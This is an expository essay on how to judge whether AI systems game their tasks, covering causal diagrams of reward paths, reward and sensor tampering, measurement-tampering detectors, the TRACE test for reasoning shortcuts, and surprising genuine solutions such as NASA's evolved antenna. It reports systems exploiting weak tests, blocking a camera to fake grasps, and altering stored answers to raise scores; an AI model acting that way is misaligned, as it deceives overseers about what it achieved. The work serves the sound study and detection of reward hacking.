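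A rule that ignores intent can count honest mistakes as hacks. Beigi and colleagues count any program as a hack if it passes at least 80% of the weak tests and less than 10% of the complete ones. That works for their purpose because most such programs in their experiment probably used the planted weaknesses. Elsewhere, the rule would also catch an honest attempt with a fault that the weak tests missed.

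A judge can separate these cases without knowing what the system intended, by asking whether the behaviour arose because it scored well. Whidden's agent watched flowers because doing so had earned reward. A model that writes a trick after reading the tests has chosen it for the score. METR's agent skipped documentation when it couldn't see the tests, so those tests can't be the reason. The answer may still be uncertain when nobody knows how developers trained the model. The question also excludes cases where a system learns the wrong goal from a correct reward, such as learning to run to the right because the prize was always there in training.

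*Eval hacking* draws a separate distinction between deliberate and accidental gaming, and calls gaming strategic when the AI acts "on purpose". This usually shows in the AI's reasoning about how it is being evaluated. A judge who relies on that sign will miss deliberate gaming when the model doesn't write such reasoning down.

Intent matters more when developers decide what to do about a system. If a model mistakes its trick for a correct solution, clarifying the task may be enough, but a model that can distinguish the two may need closer monitoring even after it stops cheating. When Beigi and colleagues switched a model's reward from weak tests to the complete tests, the model largely stopped cheating, but it could still explain how to exploit the weak tests when asked directly. It quickly resumed cheating once they restored the weak tests.

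## Tracing the route from action to reward

A judge who has ruled out luck and lack of skill still has to find out how the system got its reward, because two systems can get the same reward in different ways. For example, one arm flips the red brick and another lifts it, but both get the same reward.

A causal version of the divergence test is based on how the action led to the reward. A *causal path* is a chain of influences from the action to the reward. Under this version, a system games its task if it raises its reward along a path that doesn't pass through the intended outcome.

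### Drawing the influences

Researchers draw these paths in causal influence diagrams. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses three kinds of node. A decision node stands for what the agent chooses, a utility node for what it tries to increase, and a chance node for anything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another means changing the first can change the second, except that an arrow into a decision node shows what the agent can observe when it chooses.

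Their example is a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat to get fit. The right amount depends on the person's physical activity, which the program can't observe, so it relies on a step count from a fitness tracker. The arrow runs from activity to step count, so shaking the tracker raises the count without making the person more active.

For a reinforcement-learning agent, the nodes are its actions, the states of the world and its rewards. The designers of the brick task pictured this path to the grasping reward:

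$$\text{arm moves} \to \text{hand holds brick in the air} \to \text{underside is high} \to \text{reward}$$

The arm that flipped the brick used another one:

$$\text{arm moves} \to \text{brick turns upside down} \to \text{underside is high} \to \text{reward}$$

Both paths earn the reward by raising the brick's underside, so the judge can't tell from the height or the reward which path the arm used. The judge has to check something that differs between the paths, such as which way up the brick is.

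The designers had reason to expect a high underside and a grasp to occur together, but that doesn't show that the reward depends on the grasp. In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) explain the difference with a farmer who wants to know how a sprinkler affects the slipperiness of a pavement. If the farmer looks only at days when the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes, the season distorts the result because it influences both the sprinkler and the rain. The farmer can remove the season's influence on the sprinkler by setting it to ten minutes.

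A judge can intervene on the robot in the same way. If the judge locks the hand open and the arm still collects the grasping reward, the reward doesn't depend on a grasp.

### Which paths give an agent an incentive

A diagram can also show which parts of the world an agent might benefit from controlling. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the example of a system that recommends posts to earn clicks. The posts influence clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The designers want the system to suit the user's interests without using polarising content to make the user click more predictably.

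An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy, there is some decision $d$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

given what the agent observes. Here $U$ is the utility the agent gets, and $U_{X_d}$ is what it would get if $X$ took the value it would have had under decision $d$ while the agent still acted as the policy prescribes.

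Suppose that political posts polarise users. Polarised users click on a political post with probability 0.8, and other users with probability 0.5. Everyone clicks on apolitical posts with probability 0.6. The system gets the most clicks by showing political posts, which have a click rate of 0.8. If users saw those posts but kept the opinions they would have had after apolitical ones, the click rate would be only 0.5. The system therefore has an incentive to control its users' opinions, because the higher click rate depends on polarising them.

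Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible only if a path runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility, with every arrow pointing forwards. Such a path doesn't guarantee an incentive. If polarised users were no more likely to click than anyone else, the incentive would disappear even though the arrow from opinions to clicks could stay in the diagram.

A judge can therefore use a diagram to rule out gaming but not to prove it. Suppose a robot arm scratches the table while it works. If no path leads from scratches to reward, the arm has no incentive to scratch the table. The scratches are damage that the reward didn't discourage, and they don't explain how the arm earned its score.

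*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes such incentives from intentions. An incentive concerns what optimal policies would gain or lose by controlling a variable, while an intention concerns why an agent chose its policy. The best policy for the brick reward stacks the bricks, so an analysis of optimal policies may miss an arm that got stuck at flipping. To judge that arm, we need to know which path led to its reward. The same condition still helps, because an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility.

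### Fake diamonds

The reward may also depend on a sensor that the agent can interfere with. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designers want diamonds in a goal area.

In one version, the agent can see only four nearby squares, and the program rewards it for each diamond in its most recent view of the goal area. There is one real diamond. The agent can also step on a special square that adds a fake diamond to its view. The fake diamond stays in view wherever the agent goes, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by adding a fake diamond to each of the four visible squares and then going to the goal area.

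The intended path and the bypass again join before the reward:

$$\text{agent moves} \to \text{diamonds in goal area} \to \text{camera view} \to \text{reward}$$

$$\text{agent moves} \to \text{pictures on lens} \to \text{camera view} \to \text{reward}$$

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with the input to its reward function if it changes the relationship between the relevant facts and that input beyond the range the designers intended. They include a range because ordinary behaviour also changes the relationship. For example, if the agent turns its head, the camera may lose sight of a diamond that is still there, but this isn't tampering. Somebody has to choose the range, and the diagram doesn't show how.

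The relationship also has to concern the facts that matter for the task. A camera with a picture taped to its lens still correctly shows whatever is in front of it, so its relationship to the world as a whole hasn't changed. A judge can detect the tampering only by asking whether the view still depends on where the diamonds are.

Flipping the brick isn't tampering in this sense. The program had the correct height for the underside but rewarded a state that the designers didn't want. Both cases count as gaming under the causal version, because in both the intended outcome didn't produce the reward, but they need different fixes. The designers of the brick task had to change the formula, while the designers of the grid would have to protect the camera or make the reward less dependent on it.

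An agent may change the reward function itself. In another version of the grid, some squares switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises its reward sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

In principle, designers can prevent tampering with the inputs by making the reward depend on everything the agent has done and seen. Everitt and colleagues point out that a suitable reward exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. In the version with fake diamonds, the program could reward only an agent that steps up, steps right and then stops. They concede that this has little practical use, because anyone who can specify the correct actions could usually program them directly. An agent that found a different but equally good route would also go unrewarded.

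### The claw and the camera

In a real case of the same kind, researchers in 2017 trained a robot claw to grasp objects, using a reward inferred from human judgements. A person occasionally watched two video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. Dharna and colleagues recount that people saw the scene from a single viewpoint, and that the claw learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

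$$\text{claw moves} \to \text{object in claw} \to \text{video} \to \text{person's choice} \to \text{reward}$$

$$\text{claw moves} \to \text{claw in front of object} \to \text{video} \to \text{person's choice} \to \text{reward}$$

The reward went wrong before the people answered, because the video looked the same whether or not the claw was holding anything. The camera worked, and we have no reason to think the people answered carelessly.

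A judge could test this by making the intended outcome impossible, for example by fastening the object to the table. If people still prefer the clips in which the claw hovers in front of the object, the reward can't have come from grasping. Adding a second camera at the side is simpler, because it shows whether there is a gap between the claw and the object.

Blocking the view can't count as tampering in itself, since a claw that grasps properly may also pass in front of the object. The judge has to look for clips in which the claw seems to grasp the object only from the camera's angle.

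To fix this, the researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The claw could still move in front of the object, so the path from the claw's position to the video remained. But a person who can see the gap between them is less likely to choose that clip, which weakens the path from the video to the reward.

Chatbot rewards have similar paths. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) draws an answer as the source of two kinds of features, those containing the information that should determine the reward and those that shouldn't affect it, such as length or style. If an arrow runs from the second kind to the learned reward, a chatbot can score better without improving its answers.

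*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a more extreme diagram, in which an answer's surface features affect the estimated reward but the answer has no effect on what people truly prefer. This diagram describes pure gaming, so a judge also needs to include the intended path, in which the answer does affect true preference. Otherwise, no answer could count as a real improvement.

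Developers can work on either path. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) reviews several methods, including one that adds training examples to counteract misleading surface features and another that varies the features that ought to matter so that they influence the reward more strongly. Both methods require someone to decide first which features ought to matter.

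### Scoring an action with part of the world held still

If a judge or designer knows which path is unwanted, they can calculate what an action would have earned without that path. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training agents on this calculation. They select the variables that the agent shouldn't use as a means to its ends, and score each action as if those variables took the values they would have under a default action.

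Write $Z$ for the protected variables, $a$ for the action and $\bar a$ for the default. The score is, up to a constant,

$$U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}$$

which is the return from action $a$ when $Z$ behaves as it would after $\bar a$.

In the paper's simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way.

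Farquhar and colleagues make the person's position a protected variable, which the agent's calculation fixes at "on the path". The short way is then always blocked in the calculation, so pushing the person gains nothing and the agent takes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way, because the calculation starts from the person's new position. The agent therefore responds to changes in the protected variable but has no incentive to cause them.

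A judge can use the same calculation after the event. In the brick task, suppose the protected variable is the brick's orientation and the default is an arm that stays still. The arm that flipped the brick earned 0.25 a step. If the brick had stayed upright, its underside would have stayed on the table and the arm would have earned 0. An arm that lifts the brick would keep its 0.25, because its reward doesn't depend on turning the brick over.

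The result depends on the default, even when the users and the system stay the same. In the earlier example with political posts, suppose the designers protect users' opinions and make apolitical posts the default. Political posts then score 0.5 and apolitical ones 0.6, so the system shows apolitical posts. If political posts are the default, the calculation holds users' opinions fixed in their polarised state. Political posts then score 0.8 and apolitical ones 0.6, so the system shows political posts.

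Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the protected values. Designers can simulate what would happen under a policy they trust, predict how the protected variables normally change, or keep those variables at their current values. Farquhar and colleagues prefer the first, but it requires a good simulation.

Experiments usually can't measure these scores beyond a single step. Suppose a post affects how long a user stays on the site, which then affects both the user's opinions and later clicks. To calculate the score, designers must work out the opinions using the length of stay under the default post, and the clicks using the length of stay under the actual post. Only one of these lengths can be observed for any real visit. Designers can calculate both in a simulator, but elsewhere they have to make further assumptions.

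Someone also has to draw the diagram and decide what to protect, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. A poor choice can penalise honest work. For example, if a brick starts upside down and the arm has to turn it over before stacking it, a calculation that assumes the brick stays upside down may deny the arm credit for a necessary step.

Even a well-chosen objective removes only the incentive to change users' preferences, so the system may still change them. In a simulated recommendation system, Farquhar and colleagues found that their method for removing this incentive slowed changes in preferences without meaningful harm to accuracy. Some change remained, as it did even with random recommendations, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. A judge who finds that users' preferences have changed therefore can't conclude that the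 system gained from changing them.

### Good readings for an abnormal reason

Often nobody can map the paths from action to reward in advance. A judge may know that several measurements look good but not whether the intended outcome produced them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets to test whether language models can help with this.

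The simplest uses short Python programs about a diamond in a vault. Each begins with the diamond inside. Lines written for a "protector" and a "robber" then change the vault, and the program takes three readings: how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's text description includes the word "Diamond". When all three readings are good, the example is a *real positive* if the diamond is there and a *fake positive* if it is gone.

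In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock in the vault is just as hard. The protector has also replaced the functions that report the shine and the description, so those readings stay good whatever the vault contains.

The researchers trained a model to predict the readings, then tried to extract from it whether the diamond was really there. They could use a trusted set of simple programs, in which good readings always meant the diamond was there. For the remaining programs, they had the readings but didn't tell the model whether the diamond was there.

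One of their techniques relies on failed attempts at tampering, which change one reading but miss another, so that the readings disagree. The researchers trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise these cases, then applied it to cases where every reading was good. They hoped that successful tampering would resemble failed tampering.

| Dataset | What the detector must establish | Result |
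|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is still there | Four techniques clearly beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Whether the AI made the money or fooled the auditor | The failed-attempts technique did best, but was far from perfect |
| Edited texts | Whether a particular condition triggered the edits | Some improvement on the baselines |
| Python functions | Whether a function is correct or merely passes the listed tests | No technique beat the best simple baseline |

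The techniques failed on the Python functions, which are closest to a problem developers already face. Roger and colleagues suggest that the dataset may partly explain the failure, since a function that fails some tests doesn't leave strong evidence of tampering. Their models were also small by today's standards, with at most about 7 billion parameters. Nobody had trained a system to evade the detectors, which would make detection harder.

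These experiments were the first to build on *mechanistic anomaly detection*, an idea that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2022. In trusted cases, several sensors agree because the diamond is there and affects all of them. In a new case, they may agree because someone has altered them. Christiano proposed flagging a case if its good readings arise for a different reason than usual, so that a judge would not need a list of possible tricks.

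An honest case can be unusual too, so Roger and colleagues want a detector that accepts real positives even when they look unlike anything in the trusted set. One of their techniques learns to distinguish trusted good readings from untrusted ones, on the assumption that the fakes look stranger than the unfamiliar real ones. It worked fairly well on the diamonds, less well on the stories and not at all on the functions. So far, the experiments support the idea where tampering leaves traces, but give little support elsewhere.

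### How much reasoning the answer needed

If a model reasons in writing before it answers, a judge can sometimes test how it reached the answer without looking inside the model. The model is meant to work through the problem and get its answer from that reasoning. If it took a shortcut, the answer came from somewhere else, such as a leaked solution, and the written reasoning may only make it look as if the model solved the problem.

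*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* introduced TRACE, a test that stops a model's reasoning at various points, forces the model to answer at once, and records how much reward the answers earn on average. Early answers should do badly if the model needed the reasoning, but should already do well if it used a shortcut.

The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept. Suppose the researchers cut the reasoning off at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. An honest model might earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 at these points, which gives an area of about 0.28. A model that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.8 at 0% and 1 at every later point, which gives an area of about 0.98. The researchers flag a response if its score is higher than the model's average score before training.

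The researchers tested this with planted loopholes. In one maths task, they disguised the correct answer as the problem's ID number. In another, the checker also accepted any negative number. Some models trained on the second loophole reasoned normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. A language model that read the reasoning usually missed this, but TRACE detected it because the models also gave negative answers when the researchers interrupted them early.

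The researchers reported F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases the detector catches, up to a maximum of 1. In one comparison using a model with 3 billion parameters, TRACE scored almost 1.0 on maths problems with leaked answers, while a much larger model that read the reasoning levelled off at about 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1.

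TRACE also helped find a loophole that hadn't been described to the detector. The researchers grouped responses by score and had a language model compare the groups, and the model identified the ID numbers.

Reading the reasoning still has advantages. When the researchers replaced a leaked answer such as 12 with a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3, the model had to work out the result, and the largest monitor could catch the shortcut. TRACE is most useful when the shortcut is so easy that the model doesn't need to write about it.

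A high TRACE score can also have an innocent cause. A model may know the answer to an easy problem immediately but keep reasoning anyway, or it may guess the answer to a multiple-choice question. The threshold is unreliable if the model was already cheating before training, because its early scores would be too high. The researchers also expect, but haven't tested, that if developers penalised high scores during training, models would learn to reason at full length before cheating.

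TRACE measures how much the reward depended on the written reasoning, which isn't quite the same as whether the model cheated. The researchers still relied on swapping in a wrong hint for direct evidence that an answer came from the hint.

### Where the two versions disagree

The causal version and the plain divergence test give the same result in the clearest cases. They give different results when a system gets its reward by a route that doesn't depend on the intended outcome, but that outcome also occurs.

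| Case | Intended outcome | Divergence test | Causal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm lifts the brick in its hand | Brick held in the air | Success | Success |
| The arm flips the brick | Brick held in the air | Gaming | Gaming |
| The protector fakes the readings, but the robber never takes the diamond | Diamond in the vault | Success | Bypass |
| The arm lifts the brick and never stacks it | Red brick on blue brick | Suspicion, if the proxy is the grasping reward | Bypass |
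| A robot raises the brick with a ramp and slides it into place | Red brick on blue brick | Success | Success |
| The same | Hand places red brick on blue brick | Suspicion | Bypass |

In the vault case, the readings are good and the diamond is safe, so the plain test finds nothing wrong. But the readings would have been just as good without the diamond. A system that learns to fake readings will still be rewarded if the diamond disappears, so a judge has good reason to care about the bypass before any harm occurs.

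This kind of case is hard to judge even with the causal version. The diamond alone would have produced good readings, so the faking didn't raise the reward here. If the judge asks only whether the readings would have been worse without the faking, the answer is no and the system seems innocent, so the judge also has to ask whether the readings would have been worse without the diamond. Roger and colleagues left such cases out of their detector evaluation set. A diamond detector and a tampering detector would classify them in opposite ways, and the researchers considered either kind of detector useful for removing the incentive to tamper.

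The same question arises when a program solves a problem but also tries an exploit. Under the causal version, the judge has a reason to object if the exploit would have earned the reward without a working solution, even if the intended outcome doesn't mention tampering.

The causal version is stricter about intermediate rewards. If the intended outcome is a stack, the route to the grasping reward never passes through it, so even lifting a brick as intended counts as a bypass. A judge can avoid this absurd verdict by giving each part of the reward its own intended outcome, with "brick held in the air" for the grasping reward and "red brick on blue brick" for the stacking reward.

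The ramp example shows how a judge can wrongly flag a legitimate new route. The red brick ends up on the blue one, so someone who wants a tower gets what they wanted. The robot has bypassed the intended outcome only if the judge defined that outcome to include using the hand.

A node can also be too broad. If the judge draws a single node called "brick is up", both the lift and the flip pass through it, and the judge misses that the arm that flipped the brick gamed the task. To draw separate nodes for a brick held in the hand and an upside-down brick, the judge has to know that the difference matters, and the designers of the original reward hadn't thought of it.

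## Judging surprising solutions that reach the outcome

A system that reaches the intended outcome in an unexpected way hasn't gamed its task under the divergence test, because it achieved the outcome. People are often still suspicious of such solutions because many well-known exploits, such as the boat that went round in circles, also look strange.

A solution is surprising when people didn't expect it, and they can overlook a good solution as easily as a loophole. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if a specification is slightly wrong, a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss. A better algorithm will also find more of the intricate solutions that achieve the intended outcome. A strange result with a high score is a good reason to check the outcome, especially in a new simulator that may have many bugs. But once an independent check has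 confirmed the outcome, the strangeness isn't evidence of gaming.

### An antenna that no engineer would have drawn

In March 2006 NASA launched Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites to test new technology in space. The satellites needed antennas to exchange commands and data with the ground. A contractor designed one antenna by conventional methods, and Linden, Hornby and colleagues designed another with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that scores many candidate designs and makes new ones by varying the best.

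The mission's original requirements were precise:

| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Gain of at least 0 dBic between 40° and 80° from the antenna's axis, all the way round | In these directions, the signal is at least as strong as from an ideal antenna that radiates equally everywhere |
| Voltage standing wave ratio below 1.2 when transmitting and below 1.5 when receiving | Less than about 0.8% and 4% of the power is reflected where the antenna joins its cable |
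| Mass under 165 g, within a cylinder 15.24 cm high and wide | The antenna fits on the satellite |

The percentages come from the standard formula for the reflected share of the power, $\left(\frac{v-1}{v+1}\right)^2$, where $v$ is the ratio. The share is about 0.008 for a ratio of 1.2 and 0.04 for 1.5.

Each candidate was a short list of building instructions. One kind of instruction added a piece of wire of a given length, and the others turned the direction of building about one of three axes. A simulator calculated how the finished antenna would behave, and the program multiplied three penalties to get a score, with lower scores being better. In the version that produced the final design, the score was

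$$F = F_{\text{reflection}} \times F_{\text{gain}} \times F_{\text{smoothness}}$$

The last penalty favoured antennas whose signal was even all the way round, because the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute.

The gain penalty used a higher target than the mission required, so a design could miss the target slightly and still meet the requirement. This left some room for errors in the simulation. The target was 2 dBic at most angles, and a design that fell short by 1 dB received a penalty of 1. Below 0 dBic the penalty rose three times as fast, so a design at −1 dBic received 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. The program then weighted the penalties by angle.

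The first successful design had four identical arms. It met the requirements and was undergoing flight tests when the satellites' planned orbit changed to a much lower one. The antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic within 40° of its axis. An antenna with four identical arms sends no signal straight along its axis, so the design was no longer acceptable. This was not gaming, because the design achieved the outcome intended at the time.

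Linden and colleagues changed the score and restricted the search to a single wire without branches. In less than a month they had a new antenna, a small wire bent at odd angles. According to *Evolved Antenna*, a NASA web page about the mission, most human designers "would never think of such a design".

The evidence for the antenna had so far come from a simulator, and an antenna that worked only because of a simulator error would have been a clear case of gaming. The engineers therefore built the antenna and measured it in a chamber with radio-absorbing walls at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where it met the requirements.

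They also compared evolved and conventional antennas on a mock-up of the satellite, which carries one antenna on top and one underneath. Efficiency was 38% with two conventional antennas, 80% with one of each kind, and 93% with two evolved ones. These figures may overstate the evolved design's advantage. Carlisle and Webb explain in *Space Technology 5*, a report on the flight, that the contractor had shaped the conventional antenna's beam for the original orbit. The evolved antenna in the graph that accompanies the percentages also has a different design number from the one that flew. Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011) provide a fairer comparison in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, reporting that two antennas evolved for the original requirements also outperformed the contractor's.

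Each satellite flew with one antenna of each kind. Carlisle and Webb write that the three-month mission used the evolved antennas extensively and that they "performed very well". NASA's *Enabling Technologies*, a summary of the mission's results, records that the antenna operated well within its specification. Carlisle and Webb give no gain measured in orbit, so the flight confirms that the antenna worked but not the exact figures from the ground.

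If the intended outcome was communication with the satellites, the antenna achieved it. Its shape isn't evidence of gaming, because nobody wanted a particular shape. The claim that it was better than the contractor's antenna is a little less certain, but the verdict on gaming doesn't depend on that.

### Winning with a move that looked like a mistake

AlphaGo's Move 37 is a simpler case because the proxy and the intended outcome were almost the same. DeepMind built the program to win at Go, and the rules of Go determine who has won.

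AlphaGo played the move in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in Seoul in March 2016. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, who was there with DeepMind's team, as recalling that Go players were so shocked they wondered whether the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who watched with colleagues in London, remembers that their commentator briefly stopped talking and that the group spent the next hour or two trying to work out the program's strategy.

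AlphaGo won that game by resignation and the match by four games to one, according to the table of results in *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. A resignation leaves a small gap between proxy and outcome. Players resign when they think they have lost, so a program could in principle win by making an opponent's good position look hopeless. Nothing suggests that this happened in Seoul, where experts were studying every move.

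The win doesn't prove that Move 37 was good, since AlphaGo might have won with an ordinary move. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls it a "single creative play" that demonstrated the potential of AI. The way players responded is better evidence. Silver says that they now consider such a move reasonable, and Lanctot cites a 2023 study which found that people play better Go because of creative moves by AI systems. But whatever the quality of the move, AlphaGo didn't game its task, because it won by the rules.

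AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, showed how a program can depart from human practice without exploiting a loophole. Over 40 days of playing against itself, it rediscovered the standard corner patterns that people had refined over many centuries, then replaced some of them with its own, which top players now study.

Poker players had a similar surprise in 2017, when a program called Libratus beat leading professionals. When the pot is 100 dollars, people usually bet roughly 25 to 100, but Libratus sometimes bet around 10,000. Strong players had avoided such large bets because they associated them with bad players. Each evening the researchers gave the professionals a record of every hand the program had held that day, which would have helped them expose a trick, but they still lost. Large bets have since become much more common in high-stakes poker.

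### Discoveries that anyone can recheck

In mathematics and computing, people can sometimes check a result completely without knowing how the system found it. One example is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The usual method for 2×2 matrices uses eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found one that uses only seven. Applied twice, it multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

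In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices that uses 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In 2025, a later DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, found a method with 48 that works for complex numbers, and mathematicians soon found one with 48 that doesn't need complex numbers. People also improved on AlphaTensor's result for 5×5 matrices within days.

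To check such a method, it is enough to multiply out the brackets. If the first matrix has rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ and the second has rows $(e, f)$ and $(g, h)$, the top left entry of the answer should be $ae + bg$. Strassen's method calculates it as

$$(a+d)(e+h) + d(g-e) - (a+b)h + (b-d)(g+h)$$

Multiplying this out gives twelve terms, which all cancel except $ae$ and $bg$. The check covers every possible set of numbers, so a method that works only on the test cases can't pass it.

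It remains unclear what people wanted the method for. The result with 47 multiplications is correct, but it doesn't help someone who wants to multiply ordinary numbers. A lower count also doesn't guarantee a faster program, because additions and moving data take time too, so speed has to be measured separately.

Another DeepMind system, AlphaDev, optimized directly for speed. In 2023 it produced shorter routines for sorting a few items, which programmers added to a widely used C++ library. DeepMind reported gains of up to 70% for very short lists but only about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 items. It is easy to check that such small routines are correct. Three items can be in only 13 different orders, counting ties, so a checker can try them all. The speed-up is less general because it depends on the processor and the list's length.

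### One search, discoveries and exploits

Systems that search for programs can produce both real discoveries and exploits in the same project. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, a language model writes and modifies short programs, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores them.

The researchers tried it on the cap set problem. The problem uses a grid in which each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and counting wraps round so that 0 follows 2. The goal is to choose as many points as possible with no three in a line. In two dimensions, the four points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are a solution. Adding (2,2) would break the rule, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) lie in a line. In higher dimensions, the largest possible sets are mostly unknown.

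FunSearch's programs gave every point a priority, and a fixed procedure used the priorities to build a set. When the researchers read one of the best programs, they noticed that it used only each position's remainder after division by 4, so it treated many points as equivalent. They confirmed that the set it built had the same symmetry, then restricted the search to symmetric sets. This led to the largest improvement in 20 years in the known lower bound on the size of cap sets.

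Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, also told Dharna and colleagues about exploits the team saw over time. Some programs changed their own inputs or returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones. Others returned lists of identical entries, which triggered special cases in the scoring. FunSearch also found the correct answer used for comparison in the computer's memory and altered it to make it easier to match.

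It is hard to judge these cases by how strange a program looks. A program that treats positions alike whenever they leave the same remainder after division by 4 looks at least as odd as one that returns the wrong type of number. The two differ in whether their results hold up when checked again. Anyone can test on another computer whether three points of a claimed cap set lie in a line. A score that came from an altered answer in memory would disappear on a machine with the original answer.

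Tao and three colleagues had similar experiences in 2025, when they used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Some of its results were new, but the system also exploited loose verifiers, such as those that tested a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, suppose a function must stay above zero and the verifier tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function $\cos(20\pi x)$ equals 1 at each of those points but falls to −1 halfway between them.

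Testing at more points helps only until the search finds a function that varies faster. A stronger verifier also limits how steep the function can be. If the function's slope is never steeper than $L$ and the test points are $h$ apart, the function can't fall more than $Lh/2$ below the nearest tested value, so the verifier can require every tested value to be larger than $Lh/2$. For the cosine, $Lh/2$ is about 3.14, so its tested values of 1 fail. The stricter rule never accepts a function that isn't positive, though it may reject some that are.

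Lean's kernel verified the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 against a formal statement that other people had already written, except for technical details. This was a particularly strong check, so a judge can accept the result without finding the construction natural or knowing how OpenAI's agents arrived at it.

### A limit that was only an assumption

A surprising result is most suspicious when the system's designers believed it was impossible. In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to find new ways to entangle photons by randomly combining simulated lasers, crystals and other laboratory equipment. Entangled photons have linked properties. If two photons can both be red, both green or both blue, for example, physicists call the entanglement three-dimensional.

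Krenn gave the program enough equipment to make two such pairs and assumed it could achieve at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later it had found an arrangement with 10.

An exploit of a simulator looks like this at first. Agents in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game also did something their designers had thought impossible when they learned to surf on boxes, which a quirk of the simulated physics allowed. Krenn couldn't tell from the number 10 whether the program had found a fault in the simulator or something true about light.

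Krenn and Anton Zeilinger, his doctoral supervisor, spent several days working out why the arrangement gave 10. Krenn had expected each crystal to produce one pair. In the program's arrangement, the photons were in a superposition of all coming from the first crystal and all coming from the second, so their origin became one more property that could be entangled. Krenn hadn't known that Leonard Mandel's group had used the same principle in a famous experiment in the early 1990s. The limit of 9 was therefore an assumption about how people would use the crystals, not a law of physics.

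The evidence here is a theoretical explanation and an older experiment on the same principle. Krenn's group later found a connection between such experiments and graph theory, and other laboratories have since observed some of the effects it predicted. A judge in 2014 would have had less evidence, but enough to say that the result didn't come from a bug.

### Solutions that work only where people tested them

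Some solutions achieve the outcome during the test and fail afterwards. In a 2018 experiment, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play a version of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs. To save time, they had the agent practise in a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. It scored highly there, but in some early runs it had found a way of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from ever firing, and even put out fireballs that had begun to form.

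The real game doesn't work like that. The agent had found movements whose effects the network predicted wrongly, and Ha and Schmidhuber warn that such a strategy will fail in the real game. The verdict is easy because they had always wanted an agent for the real game and used the imitation only for practice.

In an older case, from 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a hardware oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. The target was 25,000 cycles a second, and the score depended on samples lasting 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but when the researchers looked at its output on an oscilloscope, they saw that the frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers.

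This circuit failed even in the laboratory, since the wave wasn't stable for longer than the samples. If the computers had sent out a perfectly regular signal, the circuit would have produced the right wave, but only until somebody switched the computers off. Whether it had achieved the outcome would depend on whether people wanted a 25,000-cycle signal in that room or a component they could use elsewhere. Anyone who asks for an oscillator almost certainly wants the component, and a judge can say so without having anticipated radio waves.

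The range of conditions is harder to settle when it includes how other people behave. Meta's program Diplodocus plays a form of the board game Diplomacy in which players can't talk. When it played Germany, normally a land power, it built a navy and left its western border weak. France could have attacked, but most players of France didn't, because they didn't regard a German navy as a threat. The strategy was very effective, although it might stop working once enough players learn to attack.

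That isn't a good reason to call it gaming. Every strategy in such a game depends on how opponents behave, and Diplodocus won against the opponents it had. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked with Meta's programs, admits that copying the opening might improve an experienced player's average results, but dislikes the risk of losing a game that was going well. The program was trained for a high average, while Zijlstra also wants consistency, so the dispute is over what people want from a player.

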